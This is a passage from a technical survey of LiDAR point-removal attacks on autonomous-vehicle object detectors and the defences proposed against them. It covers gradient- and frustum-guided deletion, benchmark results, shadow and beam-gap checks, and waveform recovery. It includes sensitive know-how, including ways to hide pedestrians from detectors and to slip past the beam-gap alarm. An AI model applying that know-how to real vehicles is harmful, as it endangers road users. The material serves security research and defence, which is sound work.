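With 200 points moved, recall for pedestrians and cyclists fell below 25% on both detectors. But that is often every point on the object. By the earlier estimate, which tends to be too high, a pedestrian has about 200 points at 19 metres and fewer beyond that. Objects within about 11 metres have far more points, and Hau and colleagues found that the attack did not drastically reduce recall for them.

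Moving ten points lowered Point-GNN's performance by about ten percentage points on cars and barely affected it on pedestrians, although a car usually has more points to lose. The stricter overlap rule for cars may explain this. With a few points gone, the detector may still report the car but place its box too inaccurately to meet that rule.

### Deleting points by gradient

Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, deleted points outright and chose them by gradient, on eight detectors. They scored each point $p_i$ by how strongly the detection loss $L$ reacts to its position:

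$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} \right\rVert$$

They then deleted the highest-scoring points over ten rounds.

Unlike Zheng and colleagues' score for single objects, this one doesn't assume that points at an object's centre carry no information. Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022) point out in *OccAM's Laser* that this assumption holds only for clouds made from computer-drawn models. A real scan can contain informative points inside a car, such as a driver seen through the side window.

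The table shows what percentage of its average precision on KITTI each detector kept. The first two columns give results for deleting 2% of the scene's points, and the last for shifting points by up to 10 cm. PDV and Voxel-RCNN are voxel-based, and 3DSSD reads raw points.

| Detector | Deleted, chosen on the same detector | Deleted, chosen on PDV | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 67.9 | 47.9 | 70.8 |
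| PointPillars | 65.1 | 49.4 | 7.3 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 64.8 | 49.5 | 80.2 |
| PointRCNN | 68.5 | 43.9 | 14.4 |
| 3DSSD | 57.8 | 53.1 | 19.1 |
| PDV | 48.1 | 48.1 | 61.6 |

A detector's resistance to shifted points is a poor guide to its resistance to deleted ones. PointPillars does badly when points shift because it encodes each point's distance from the middle of its column and from the other points there. When Zhang, Hou and Yuan left those distances out, it kept 64% of its performance instead of 7%. Deletion affects the detectors more evenly. PDV does worst, and Zhang, Hou and Yuan suggest this is because it uses the number of points in a proposed box to set its confidence.

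The 2% is a share of the whole scene. A full KITTI scan has about 120,000 points, so 2% would be 2,400, enough to erase several distant cars. The researchers give no result for deleting 2% at random. The closest comparison is in their tests of defences, where they randomly discarded 5% of the points left after the attack, and the average share of precision kept fell only from 62.3% to 62.0%. Deleting chosen points is clearly far more damaging than deleting random points across a scene, but most random deletions hit road and buildings. A fairer baseline would delete random points from the objects.

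Surprisingly, the middle column of the table shows that all seven other detectors did worse with points chosen using PDV's gradients than with points chosen using their own. A detector's own gradients are therefore a poor way to find its worst case, as they were for PointNet++. Perhaps using PDV's gradients selects more points on objects and fewer in the background.

Training on deletions helped some detectors. PDV's average precision after the attack rose from 36.5% to 58.1%, while 3DSSD's fell slightly, from 41.3% to 40.1%. A version of the training that balances the losses on intact and attacked scenes raised PDV's result to 60.8% and slightly improved its accuracy on intact scenes. The training attack used a single round, so it was weaker than the one in the tests.

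### Mapping what a detector relies on

Gradients describe small movements of a point, while an attacker wants to know what happens when it disappears. Schinagl and colleagues measured this by deletion. They ran the detector on many random subsets of a scene and compared the results with the original box $d_k$. The importance of point $j$ is the average similarity $S$ over the subsets that kept the point:

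$$\psi_{k,j} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,S(d_k, \tilde{D}) \mid \text{point } j \text{ kept}\,\right]$$

Here $\tilde{D}$ is the set of boxes the detector reports for the subset. $S$ is zero if no box of the same class overlaps the original. Otherwise, it reflects changes in confidence, position, rotation and size.

One method deletes small blocks of neighbouring points, because deleting single points would rarely change the detector's output. It deletes more blocks close to the sensor. A car at 10 metres fills about four times as many voxels as one at 50 metres, so deleting at a uniform rate would either leave the near car intact or erase the far one. The method needs no access to the network's internals, but it produces a separate map for each detected object.

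*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, June 2026) builds one map for a whole class of objects. It uses Integrated Gradients, which moves an input in small steps from a neutral starting point to its actual value and adds up the gradients taken at each step. The sum estimates how much each part of the input contributed along the whole path, whereas a single gradient covers only a tiny change at the end.

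For each object, the researchers start with all the points at the nearest corner of the region around it and move them to their true positions in 25 steps. They keep only the gradients for the predicted box that best matches the object. They add the points' scores into a 64 × 32 grid, seen from above and aligned with the object's box. They then sum the grids over many scenes from KITTI and nuScenes.

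On the resulting maps for cars 5 to 8 metres ahead, the important cells lie mostly along the edges of the box. PointPillars gives most weight to the left corner, and SECOND to an L-shape along two sides. A scanner's beams usually reach two faces of a car, so the points also fall roughly along this L-shape. Since the maps add up scores, a cell that often contains many points can rank highly even if no single point in it matters much.

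### Attacking the most important frustums first

The attack divides the region around an object into frustums, wedges that each span 1° of horizontal beam angle. It ranks the frustums by the class map and perturbs the highest-ranked first, either removing all their points or shifting the points along their beams. To build the map, the attacker needs gradients from a detector, which can be different from the one under attack.

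For KITTI cars 5 to 8 metres away, perturbing 30 of the region's 50 frustums, chosen by importance, reduced PointPillars' recall to zero. Random selection did so only when it covered all 50. The attack hid about 27% of the cars with the ten most important frustums and about 88% with 20. PointPillars can therefore still detect near cars that have lost a substantial part of their most important regions.

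Once the attack had selected the frustums, whether it removed or shifted the points made a negligible difference in the recall test. The paper's main comparison with earlier attacks, however, uses shifting for the guided attack. Both baselines in that comparison are centred on the object. One shifts points to imitate high-frequency removal, and the other deletes them to imitate the Physical Removal Attack.

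With 20 frustums on nuScenes, the guided attack hid 96.6% of cars, compared with 78.3% for the shifting baseline and 73.5% for the deleting one. On KITTI it led by about 30 percentage points. It needed only 10 frustums on nuScenes and 15 on KITTI to match the baselines' success with 20, hence the reported 25% to 50% reduction in frustums. Nobody has measured that reduction for removal alone, although the recall test suggests it would be similar.

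The high success rates for smaller targets are less impressive than they look because the attack can perturb nearly the whole object. Five frustums hid 94.5% of cars at around 25 metres, but a car 1.8 metres wide, seen from behind, covers only 4.1° at that distance. Three frustums hid 97% of pedestrians up to 20 metres away, and a pedestrian half a metre wide fits within 3° from about 10 metres onwards. Choosing which frustums to perturb still helped with pedestrians, since the baselines hid about 74% with the same number of frustums.

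Choosing the frustums that contain the most points might work as well as choosing them with the maps. The researchers compared their ranking with random and central frustums but did not test this simpler rule. If it worked equally well, the attack would reveal little about what the detectors have learned.

Maps made on one detector also work against others. Occluding 30 frustums chosen with a PointPillars map hid 94.8% of cars from SECOND, compared with 88.1% when SECOND's own map was used. This is a lenient test, because 30 frustums cover so much of the region that two quite different rankings would overlap heavily.

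It's less clear how precisely an attacker would have to aim. Moving the map about 20 cm to the right cut the attack's success rate from 99.2% to 72.3%, while moving it to the left cut the rate only to 92.9%. At 5 to 8 metres, 20 cm corresponds to an angle of roughly 1.4° to 2.3°. In a separate test, though, choosing frustums up to 4° off target left the success rate above 94%. The researchers say the sideways result needs further study.

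You, Xu and Demetriou also used the maps to choose individual points, and compared this with Hau and colleagues' random selection. On KITTI, the guided attack needed 600 points to match the success of random selection with 1,200. Both numbers are far above the 200 points that Hau and colleagues allowed, which fits their finding that near objects are hard to hide.

### What ATLAS measures over time

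These tests treat each scan separately, but some detectors combine several scans. *ATLAS*, a benchmark from June 2026, simulates point removal in driving sequences from the Waymo dataset. It alternates blocks of 32 normal scans with blocks of 32 scans in which the attacker targets one vehicle. Each block lasts about 3.2 seconds. The attack removes 90% to 100% of the points in a sector that is 10° to 60° wide and follows the vehicle. These removal rates, and the chance that the attack fails to start in a given scan, come from Sato and colleagues' measurements on real lidars.

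The table gives the percentage of attacked scans in which each detector produced no box that overlapped the target with an IoU of at least 0.7. It leaves out scans in which the attack failed to start. The bottom row gives the share of points removed within the sector.

| Detector | Scans used | 10° | 20° | 40° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 77 |
| DSVT | 1 | 84 | 100 | 93 | 71 |
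| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 84 | 100 | 93 | 68 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 75 | 94 | 84 | 59 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 72 | 99 | 82 | 54 |
| PTT | 32 | 68 | 99 | 79 | 50 |
| Points removed | – | 97 | 100 | 98 | 90 |

The attack succeeds less often with a 60° sector than with a 20° sector because the simulated laser removes fewer points when the sector is wider. When only a random tenth of the points remained, the detectors still placed an accurate box on the target in 23% to 50% of scans.

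*ATLAS* concludes that detectors with higher accuracy on normal data withstand removal better, but the number of scans a detector uses seems to matter more. DSVT is more accurate than CenterPoint-4f on normal data (74.0% against 69.1%), yet it lost the target more often at every width. All four detectors that use several scans withstood removal better than all five that use one, except at 20°, where nearly every attack succeeded.

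The benchmark also measured how often detectors missed the target as attacked scans entered and left their history. At 40°, CenterPoint-4f missed it about 47% of the time when only the current scan was attacked and about 90% of the time when all four were. Once the current scan was normal again, the rate dropped to about 15%, although the other three scans were still missing points. PTT's miss rate likewise fell from about 85% to 10% with 31 attacked scans still in its history. The current scan therefore matters more than all the earlier ones together, and an attacker has to keep removing points to keep a vehicle hidden.

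These attacks barely change scores for whole scenes. At 20°, CenterPoint lost the target in every attacked scan, but its average precision over all objects fell only from 65.7% to 62.4%.

The detectors that used more scans were, however, more easily fooled by added points. In the hardest test with a fake parked vehicle, MSF-8f reported the vehicle 54% of the time and CenterPoint 32%. *ATLAS* has not been checked against real laser equipment, so the ranking of detectors could change under a physical attack.

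### From classifiers to detectors

Wicker and Kwiatkowska's main finding, that deleting chosen points does far more damage than deleting random ones, seems to hold for detectors, though the size of the difference is less clear. The guided frustum attack beat its baselines on KITTI by about 30 percentage points. With a quarter of the points deleted, ISO beat random deletion by 23 percentage points for PointNet on KITTI objects and by 57 to 71 on ModelNet.

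These leads over the baselines don't show whether detectors are more robust than classifiers, because the attacks and their baselines differ too much. The frustum attack must perturb whole wedges and uses the same ranking for every car, whereas ISO can delete any point and searches each object separately. The frustum attack's baselines also target the centre of the object, which is a better choice than random.

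None of these studies looked for the fewest deletions that would hide a particular object. The closest work is an earlier attack that perturbs points instead of deleting them. According to Hau and colleagues, it fooled detectors 95% of the time by changing up to 150 points. ISO's delete-and-restore search could be run on the points of one pedestrian, using the confidence of that pedestrian's box instead of the class confidence. This would give a figure to compare with the 26 points that changed a car's classification to sofa.

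## Noticing that points are missing

A detector lists only the objects it finds, so its output is the same whether a pedestrian is hidden or the road is empty. The scans can still differ. On an empty road, the beams that would have hit the pedestrian reach the road or a wall further back. After a removal attack, those beams often return nothing, or a point at a random distance. Several defences look for physical signs like these, and each depends on an assumption about what the attack leaves in the scan.

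### Checking the boxes a detector reports

The first of these defences, from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020), addressed the opposite problem, in which attackers use a laser to add a fake car to the scan. A real car a few metres ahead should have about 2,000 points, but 60 false points were enough to make detectors report a car there. Real cars can have that few points if they are far away or partly hidden. The detectors had learned to detect these sparse cars, but not that a car close by and in plain view cannot have so few points.

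Their defence, CARLO, checks each reported box for this contradiction. A beam that returns from 30 metres away must have crossed empty space to get there. CARLO divides the box into cells 25 cm wide and calculates

$$f = \frac{\text{cells known to be empty}}{\text{all cells in the box}}$$

$f$ is low for a real car, which stops the beams at its surface, and high for a fake car, which most beams pass through. The calculation takes about 100 milliseconds per car, so CARLO starts with a faster test, which measures the share of points in the box's direction that lie behind it. It runs the slower test only on doubtful boxes, which brings the average time down to 8.5 milliseconds.

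On KITTI, CARLO reduced the average success rate of fake-car attacks to 5.5%. It rarely rejected real vehicles, and all those it rejected were at least 40 metres away.

CARLO can't detect removal, because a hidden object has no box to check. When Cao and colleagues removed all of an object's points, the attack succeeded every time. CARLO even made objects slightly easier to hide, because PointPillars can sometimes detect an object from its last few points, and CARLO then rejects the sparse box as a fake. To hide a pedestrian, the attack had to clear an average angle of 3.34° against PointPillars alone, but only 2.7° with CARLO added. For vehicles, the angle fell from 8.77° to 7.98°.

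### Shadows and gaps

A solid object blocks lidar beams, leaving a shadow behind it where the scan has no points. In 2022 Hau, Demetriou and Lupu proposed using shadows to find objects whose points an attacker had pushed back along the beams. Their method looks for a shadow that no detected object explains, then searches for stray points in the same direction. It assumes that the object's points are still in the scan, close to their true positions. Cao and colleagues tested it on 40 pedestrians and 40 vehicles from KITTI whose points they had removed completely, and it missed all 80.

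They then proposed a version that doesn't need any stray points. It works out the shadow that each detected object should cast and subtracts these from the shadows in the scan. If more than about 15 cubic metres of shadow remain, it raises an alarm. This assumes that detected objects account for every large shadow in an ordinary scene. They set the threshold using vehicles, so it may not suit smaller targets.

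Their second proposal is a simpler check that calculates the horizontal angle of every point, sorts the angles and raises an alarm if two adjacent angles differ by more than 1°. This works because the kind of laser removal attack they studied removes the points from every beam in a sector, including beams aimed at the road. A real obstacle leaves no such gap because it returns points of its own.

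| Check | Attacked data | Attacks caught | Clean data | Clean cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows | 80 simulated attacks on KITTI objects | 91.2% | 80 cases | 82.5% |
| Beam gaps | 3,000 simulated attacks on KITTI objects | 100% | about 7,480 KITTI scenes | 99.98% |
| Beam gaps | 611 scans from a real attack on a VLP-16 | 100% | 75 scans from the same lidar | 100% |

A pass rate of 82.5% sounds respectable, but a car runs the check continuously. KITTI's scanner completes ten turns a second, or 600 a minute. If each scan counted as one case, the shadow check would raise

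$$600 \times (1 - 0.825) = 105$$

false alarms a minute. With only 80 clean cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 165. At the same rate, the beam-gap check would raise one false alarm about every eight minutes.

Waiting for several alarms in a row would help if errors in successive scans were independent. Five false alarms in a row would then occur about once every ten minutes, but the check would catch only 63% of attacks within their first five scans. The errors probably aren't independent, because a patch of background that looks like a shadow in one scan is likely to look like one in the next. Waiting also uses up distance that the car may need for braking.

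The beam-gap check is also much faster than projecting shadows, at 7.9 milliseconds per scan. But a single point in the right direction can close a gap. High-frequency removal left about 22% of the points in place on the VLP-16, or roughly 18 points per degree, so a gap of a full degree would be very unlikely if the surviving points were spread evenly. The false points that this attack adds would fill the sector further. An attacker who can place individual false points could also put one in each degree. A pedestrian half a metre wide covers less than 1° beyond about 30 metres, so a narrow enough attack could hide one without triggering the alarm. Cao and colleagues didn't test an attack designed to evade the check, and they say the method can't detect attacks that add points or push them back.

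### Shadow checks on ordinary scenes

In June 2026, You, Xu and Demetriou tested the 2022 shadow method on a much larger set of attack-free scenes for their *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*. The method's code had not been released, so they wrote their own version. It raised false alarms in 4,561 of 7,481 KITTI scenes, or 61%. They reviewed the results by hand and found that the method often mistook naturally sparse background for a shadow.

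This is hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' test, in which their version of the same method raised no false alarms on clean data. The choice of test cases may explain part of the difference. Cao and colleagues began with 200 objects and discarded the 120 that fell outside the region the method examines, whereas You, Xu and Demetriou used every scene. The two implementations may also differ. A car has to handle every scene it meets, so the larger test is probably the better guide to false alarms on the road, though it doesn't measure how many attacks the method would catch.

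CARLO would not help much against their own attack, which clears only the frustums that matter most to a detector. They point out that even if a defender had the correct box for a hidden car, its point density would look less abnormal, because many of the car's points would remain.

They also tried discarding frustums at random to disrupt the attack. The attack perturbed 30 frustums around each car, and the table shows how often the car stayed hidden from the detector.

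| Frustums dropped | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars hidden (%) | 99.2 | 98.2 | 94.0 | 85.6 | 72.4 | 59.1 |

Even with ten frustums dropped, the detector missed most of the cars. You, Xu and Demetriou conclude that randomising the input isn't enough, and suggest changing how detectors are trained instead.

Dropping frustums helped, which is odd because discarding more of the scan can't restore a car's missing points. It might help by removing shifted points that confuse the detector, but shifting and removing points did about equal damage in the same researchers' recall test, so displaced points don't seem to matter much. Dropping a frustum in this test may instead have meant excluding it from the attack, leaving its points intact. The table would then show how much of the attack has to fail before detectors recover, and a car couldn't use the method as a defence.

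### Comparing with earlier scans

Objects don't vanish between one scan and the next. If a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h, the next scan, a tenth of a second later, should show them at about 38 metres. If they had stepped behind a van, the scan would contain points from the van, and if they had walked out of the way, it would contain points from whatever was behind them. After a removal attack, the scan contains neither, and a temporal check can look for that gap.

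The check assumes that the car detected the object before the attack began. In Sato, Suzuki and colleagues' road tests, the attack hid the pedestrian in every scan between 70 and 40 metres. If an attack starts before the pedestrian comes into range, the check has no earlier detection to compare with.

An attack can also last longer than the system's memory. Suppose a car at 60 km/h stops detecting a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and keeps them in memory for one second. After that second, the pedestrian is 23 metres away, and the car needs about 20 metres to brake. A longer memory would help, but the car would also keep reacting to pedestrians who had left long ago.

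There is little evidence on how well temporal checks catch removal. You, Xu and Demetriou list an earlier temporal check, 3D-TC2, among the defences aimed mainly at added objects. The closest evidence comes from the multi-scan detectors in *ATLAS*, which mostly failed to detect the vehicle once every scan in their history was under attack.

### Comparing with cameras and radar

A laser attack on the lidar leaves the camera image intact, so a disagreement between the two sensors could reveal the attack. The combined detectors covered earlier use the camera differently, and they mostly missed the object when its lidar points were removed.

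Cao and colleagues' results suggest that some of those detectors can still roughly locate an object after its points are removed. With all of a vehicle's points removed, Frustum-ConvNet found only 6% of vehicles at its default threshold, an overlap of 0.7 with the true box. Averaged over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, it found 29%. Probably the camera still gives the right direction but the distance is wrong. Such a rough box is of little use for planning a route, but it could be enough to raise an alarm.

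Miroslav Pajic, who has studied lidar attacks on systems that combine lidar with cameras, recommends stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two overlapping views. But Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Cyber attacks can fool lidar on autonomous vehicles* reports that Spencer Hallyburton, a doctoral candidate in Pajic's laboratory, cautioned that nobody had sufficiently validated any software for deciding whether the lidar and cameras agree, or what to do if they don't.

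Radar measures distance with radio waves, so an infrared laser shouldn't affect it. But radar produces a much coarser picture than lidar, and a pedestrian reflects radio waves far more weakly than a car does. Cao and colleagues tested lidar combined with cameras but not with radar.

These comparisons still work during a long attack because they use only the current measurements. They fail if the attacker interferes with both sensors at once, or if the second sensor is already working poorly, as a camera might at night.

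### Comparing with other vehicles

In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues have vehicles share their lidar scans. They assume an attacker can aim at only one lidar at a time, so a neighbouring vehicle's lidar would still capture the real scene.

Each vehicle first removes the ground and any mapped structures, such as walls, from its scan. Around each remaining obstacle it marks an occupied area, which consists of the obstacle's footprint and the space it hides. Let $U_A$ be everything that the attacked vehicle marks and $U_B$ everything its neighbour marks. The system treats the overlap as unsafe:

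$$U_{\text{unsafe}} = U_A \cap U_B$$

This works well against fake obstacles. Only the attacked vehicle sees the fake one, so it drops out of the overlap.

To flag a hidden pedestrian, the method needs the attacked vehicle to mark the area too. Zhang, Li and colleagues assume that the false points stay in the scan, somewhere between the lidar and the pedestrian. The vehicle then treats everything behind those points as hidden, and the pedestrian falls inside the overlap. But Cao and colleagues' attack places its false points so close to the lidar that the sensor or the driving software discards them. Unless the system can read the data before that happens, $U_A$ is empty in that direction, and so is the overlap. The method then leaves the pedestrian out of the unsafe area, even though the neighbour can see them.

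If a system used everything that either vehicle marks, it would keep the pedestrian but also every fake obstacle. The two kinds of attack therefore require opposite rules. The system could choose between the rules if it had another sign that points had been removed, such as a beam gap.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the method only in a driving simulator. Two vehicles stood 20 metres apart with a pedestrian between them, and false points appeared 8 metres ahead of the attacked vehicle. The method correctly identified all four cases they tried: a fake obstacle, two removal attacks and a scene without an attack.

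Like the camera comparison, this method can cope with a long attack but not with one on both lidars. It also needs a neighbour with a clear view and a trustworthy data link, since a neighbour could send a false scan. On an empty road at night, there may be no neighbour.

### Recovering the points from the returned light

The checks so far start from a finished point cloud. To produce it, the lidar first records how the brightness of each beam's returning light changes over time, which is called the full waveform. It then picks out a peak, usually the strongest, converts its timing into a distance and discards the rest of the waveform.

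High-frequency removal, also called jamming, adds strong false pulses to the signal the lidar receives, so the lidar picks the wrong peak. The real echo is usually still there, but weaker. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues built a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to recover the real echo (*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, April 2026).

Many newer lidars measure several directions at once, and the network relies partly on this. The attacker's light spreads over the whole sensor, so the same false pulses reach the receivers for all of those directions at the same moment. Real echoes arrive at different times because the beams hit objects at different distances. False pulses also tend to be stronger and more uniform than light reflected from an object.

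PULSAR-Net's input for one full turn of the lidar is a block of 32 vertical angles, 1,800 horizontal angles and 800 time steps. The network labels each part of the signal as background, real echo or attack, and then blanks out the attack. The strongest remaining peak gives the recovered point. This method works from light that the object really reflected, so it doesn't have to estimate a missing shape as the repair methods for single objects described earlier do.

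Ordinary driving datasets don't include waveforms, so Yoshida and colleagues simulated them. They turned each point in KITTI and nuScenes scans into a pulse, added a train of false pulses across the 90° ahead of the car, and randomly shifted each false pulse by up to 20 nanoseconds. For each dataset, they used 1,000 scenes for training and 100 for testing.

A point counted as recovered if it landed within half a metre of its true position along the beam. With five directions measured at once, the network recovered 86.1% of the points on nuScenes and 89.9% on KITTI, compared with about 3% without a defence. When the lidar measured only one direction at a time, the rates fell to 68.0% and 73.2%. Simply subtracting the average signal of the five receivers recovered 38.3% and 30.3%.

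They also tested PULSAR-Net on a real lidar, built with a major supplier, that outputs its full waveform and measures 96 directions at once. They attacked it with a jamming device in parked and driving scenes, with vehicles between 3 and 59 metres away. They had trained the network only on simulated nuScenes data. The next table gives the detectors' average precision, in per cent. The simulated results are for 110 directions at once.

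| Test and detector | No attack | Jammed | After PULSAR-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated nuScenes, PointPillars | 69.9 | 0 | 65.5 |
| Simulated nuScenes, CenterPoint | 72.7 | 0 | 59.0 |
| Simulated KITTI, PointPillars | 57.5 | 0 | 48.1 |
| Simulated KITTI, PV-RCNN | 74.8 | 0 | 55.7 |
| Real lidar, parked, CenterPoint | 67.1 | 0 | 69.4 |
| Real lidar, driving, CenterPoint | not recorded | 0.2 | 63.1 |

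Yoshida and colleagues describe the recovery on simulated nuScenes data as almost complete. That description fits PointPillars, but CenterPoint loses about 14 percentage points. They acknowledge weaker results on KITTI, where PV-RCNN loses 19 percentage points.

On the real lidar, CenterPoint found 92% of the vehicles that the attack had erased in parked scenes and 73% in driving scenes. These figures use an overlap threshold of 0.4, which is more lenient than the 0.7 that KITTI uses for cars. Speeds in the driving scenes reached only 30.5 km/h. The researchers couldn't repeat the drives without the attack, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining 27% CenterPoint would have missed anyway.

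PULSAR-Net has the strongest result of any defence against removal at the sensor, because it recovers the object instead of only raising an alarm. It works only if the real echo reaches the receiver and survives there. A mirror that deflects the beam leaves no echo to recover, and radio interference that swamps the receiving circuit might leave none either. The method also needs a lidar that outputs its waveform. Speed is less of a problem, since PULSAR-Net processes about 32 scans a second on a high-end graphics card.

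### What to do after an alarm

When a defence can't recover the missing points, the car can measure at most the direction of the gap and the angle it covers. A 10° gap is 1.7 metres wide at 10 metres away and 5.2 metres wide at 30 metres away. The gap could contain a pedestrian, a stationary car or nothing at all.

The most dangerous response is to treat the gap as empty road. Cao and colleagues simulated this with Apollo on a road with a 32 km/h speed limit. The car stopped more than 10 metres before the obstacle when there was no attack, but sped up towards the limit when the obstacle was hidden. It could fail to stop in time even when the obstacle was in the attacked sector for only 40% of the journey.

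A safer rule would be to treat the gap as occupied until another sensor or a later scan shows that it's clear. The car then has to be able to stop within the distance it knows to be free. At speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before braking and a deceleration $a$, it needs

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a half-second delay and the braking distance that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues give for 60 km/h, a vehicle needs about 28 metres to stop at that speed and 9 metres at 30 km/h, so slowing down early helps a lot.

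The last clean scan can show how much of the road ahead was free, but it soon goes out of date. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres a second can move from the pavement into the middle of a lane in about two seconds. If the attack began before a part of the road came into view, there is no clean scan of that part.

A car could also steer around the gap. In a simulation by Zhang, Li and colleagues, a car successfully drove around an unsafe area, but that area was small and two vehicles had helped to locate it. A gap straight ahead may cover the whole road.

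*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) notes that most defences try to correct what the car perceives and assume that this will usually work. It examines whether the controller that steers and brakes can keep the car safe when perception stays wrong. A controller can respond to a gap in the point cloud only if the perception software reports it, and a plain list of detected objects can't represent gaps.

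Braking hard at every alarm would cause other problems. Even one hard stop every eight minutes would be unacceptable on a busy road, and 105 alarms a minute would make the car undrivable. Sun and colleagues warn that hard braking can injure passengers, and that an attacker could block traffic by using a fake obstacle to keep a car at a standstill. An attacker could do the same by deliberately triggering the gap alarm. Braking gently would reduce the risk of injury, but the attacker could still hold up traffic.
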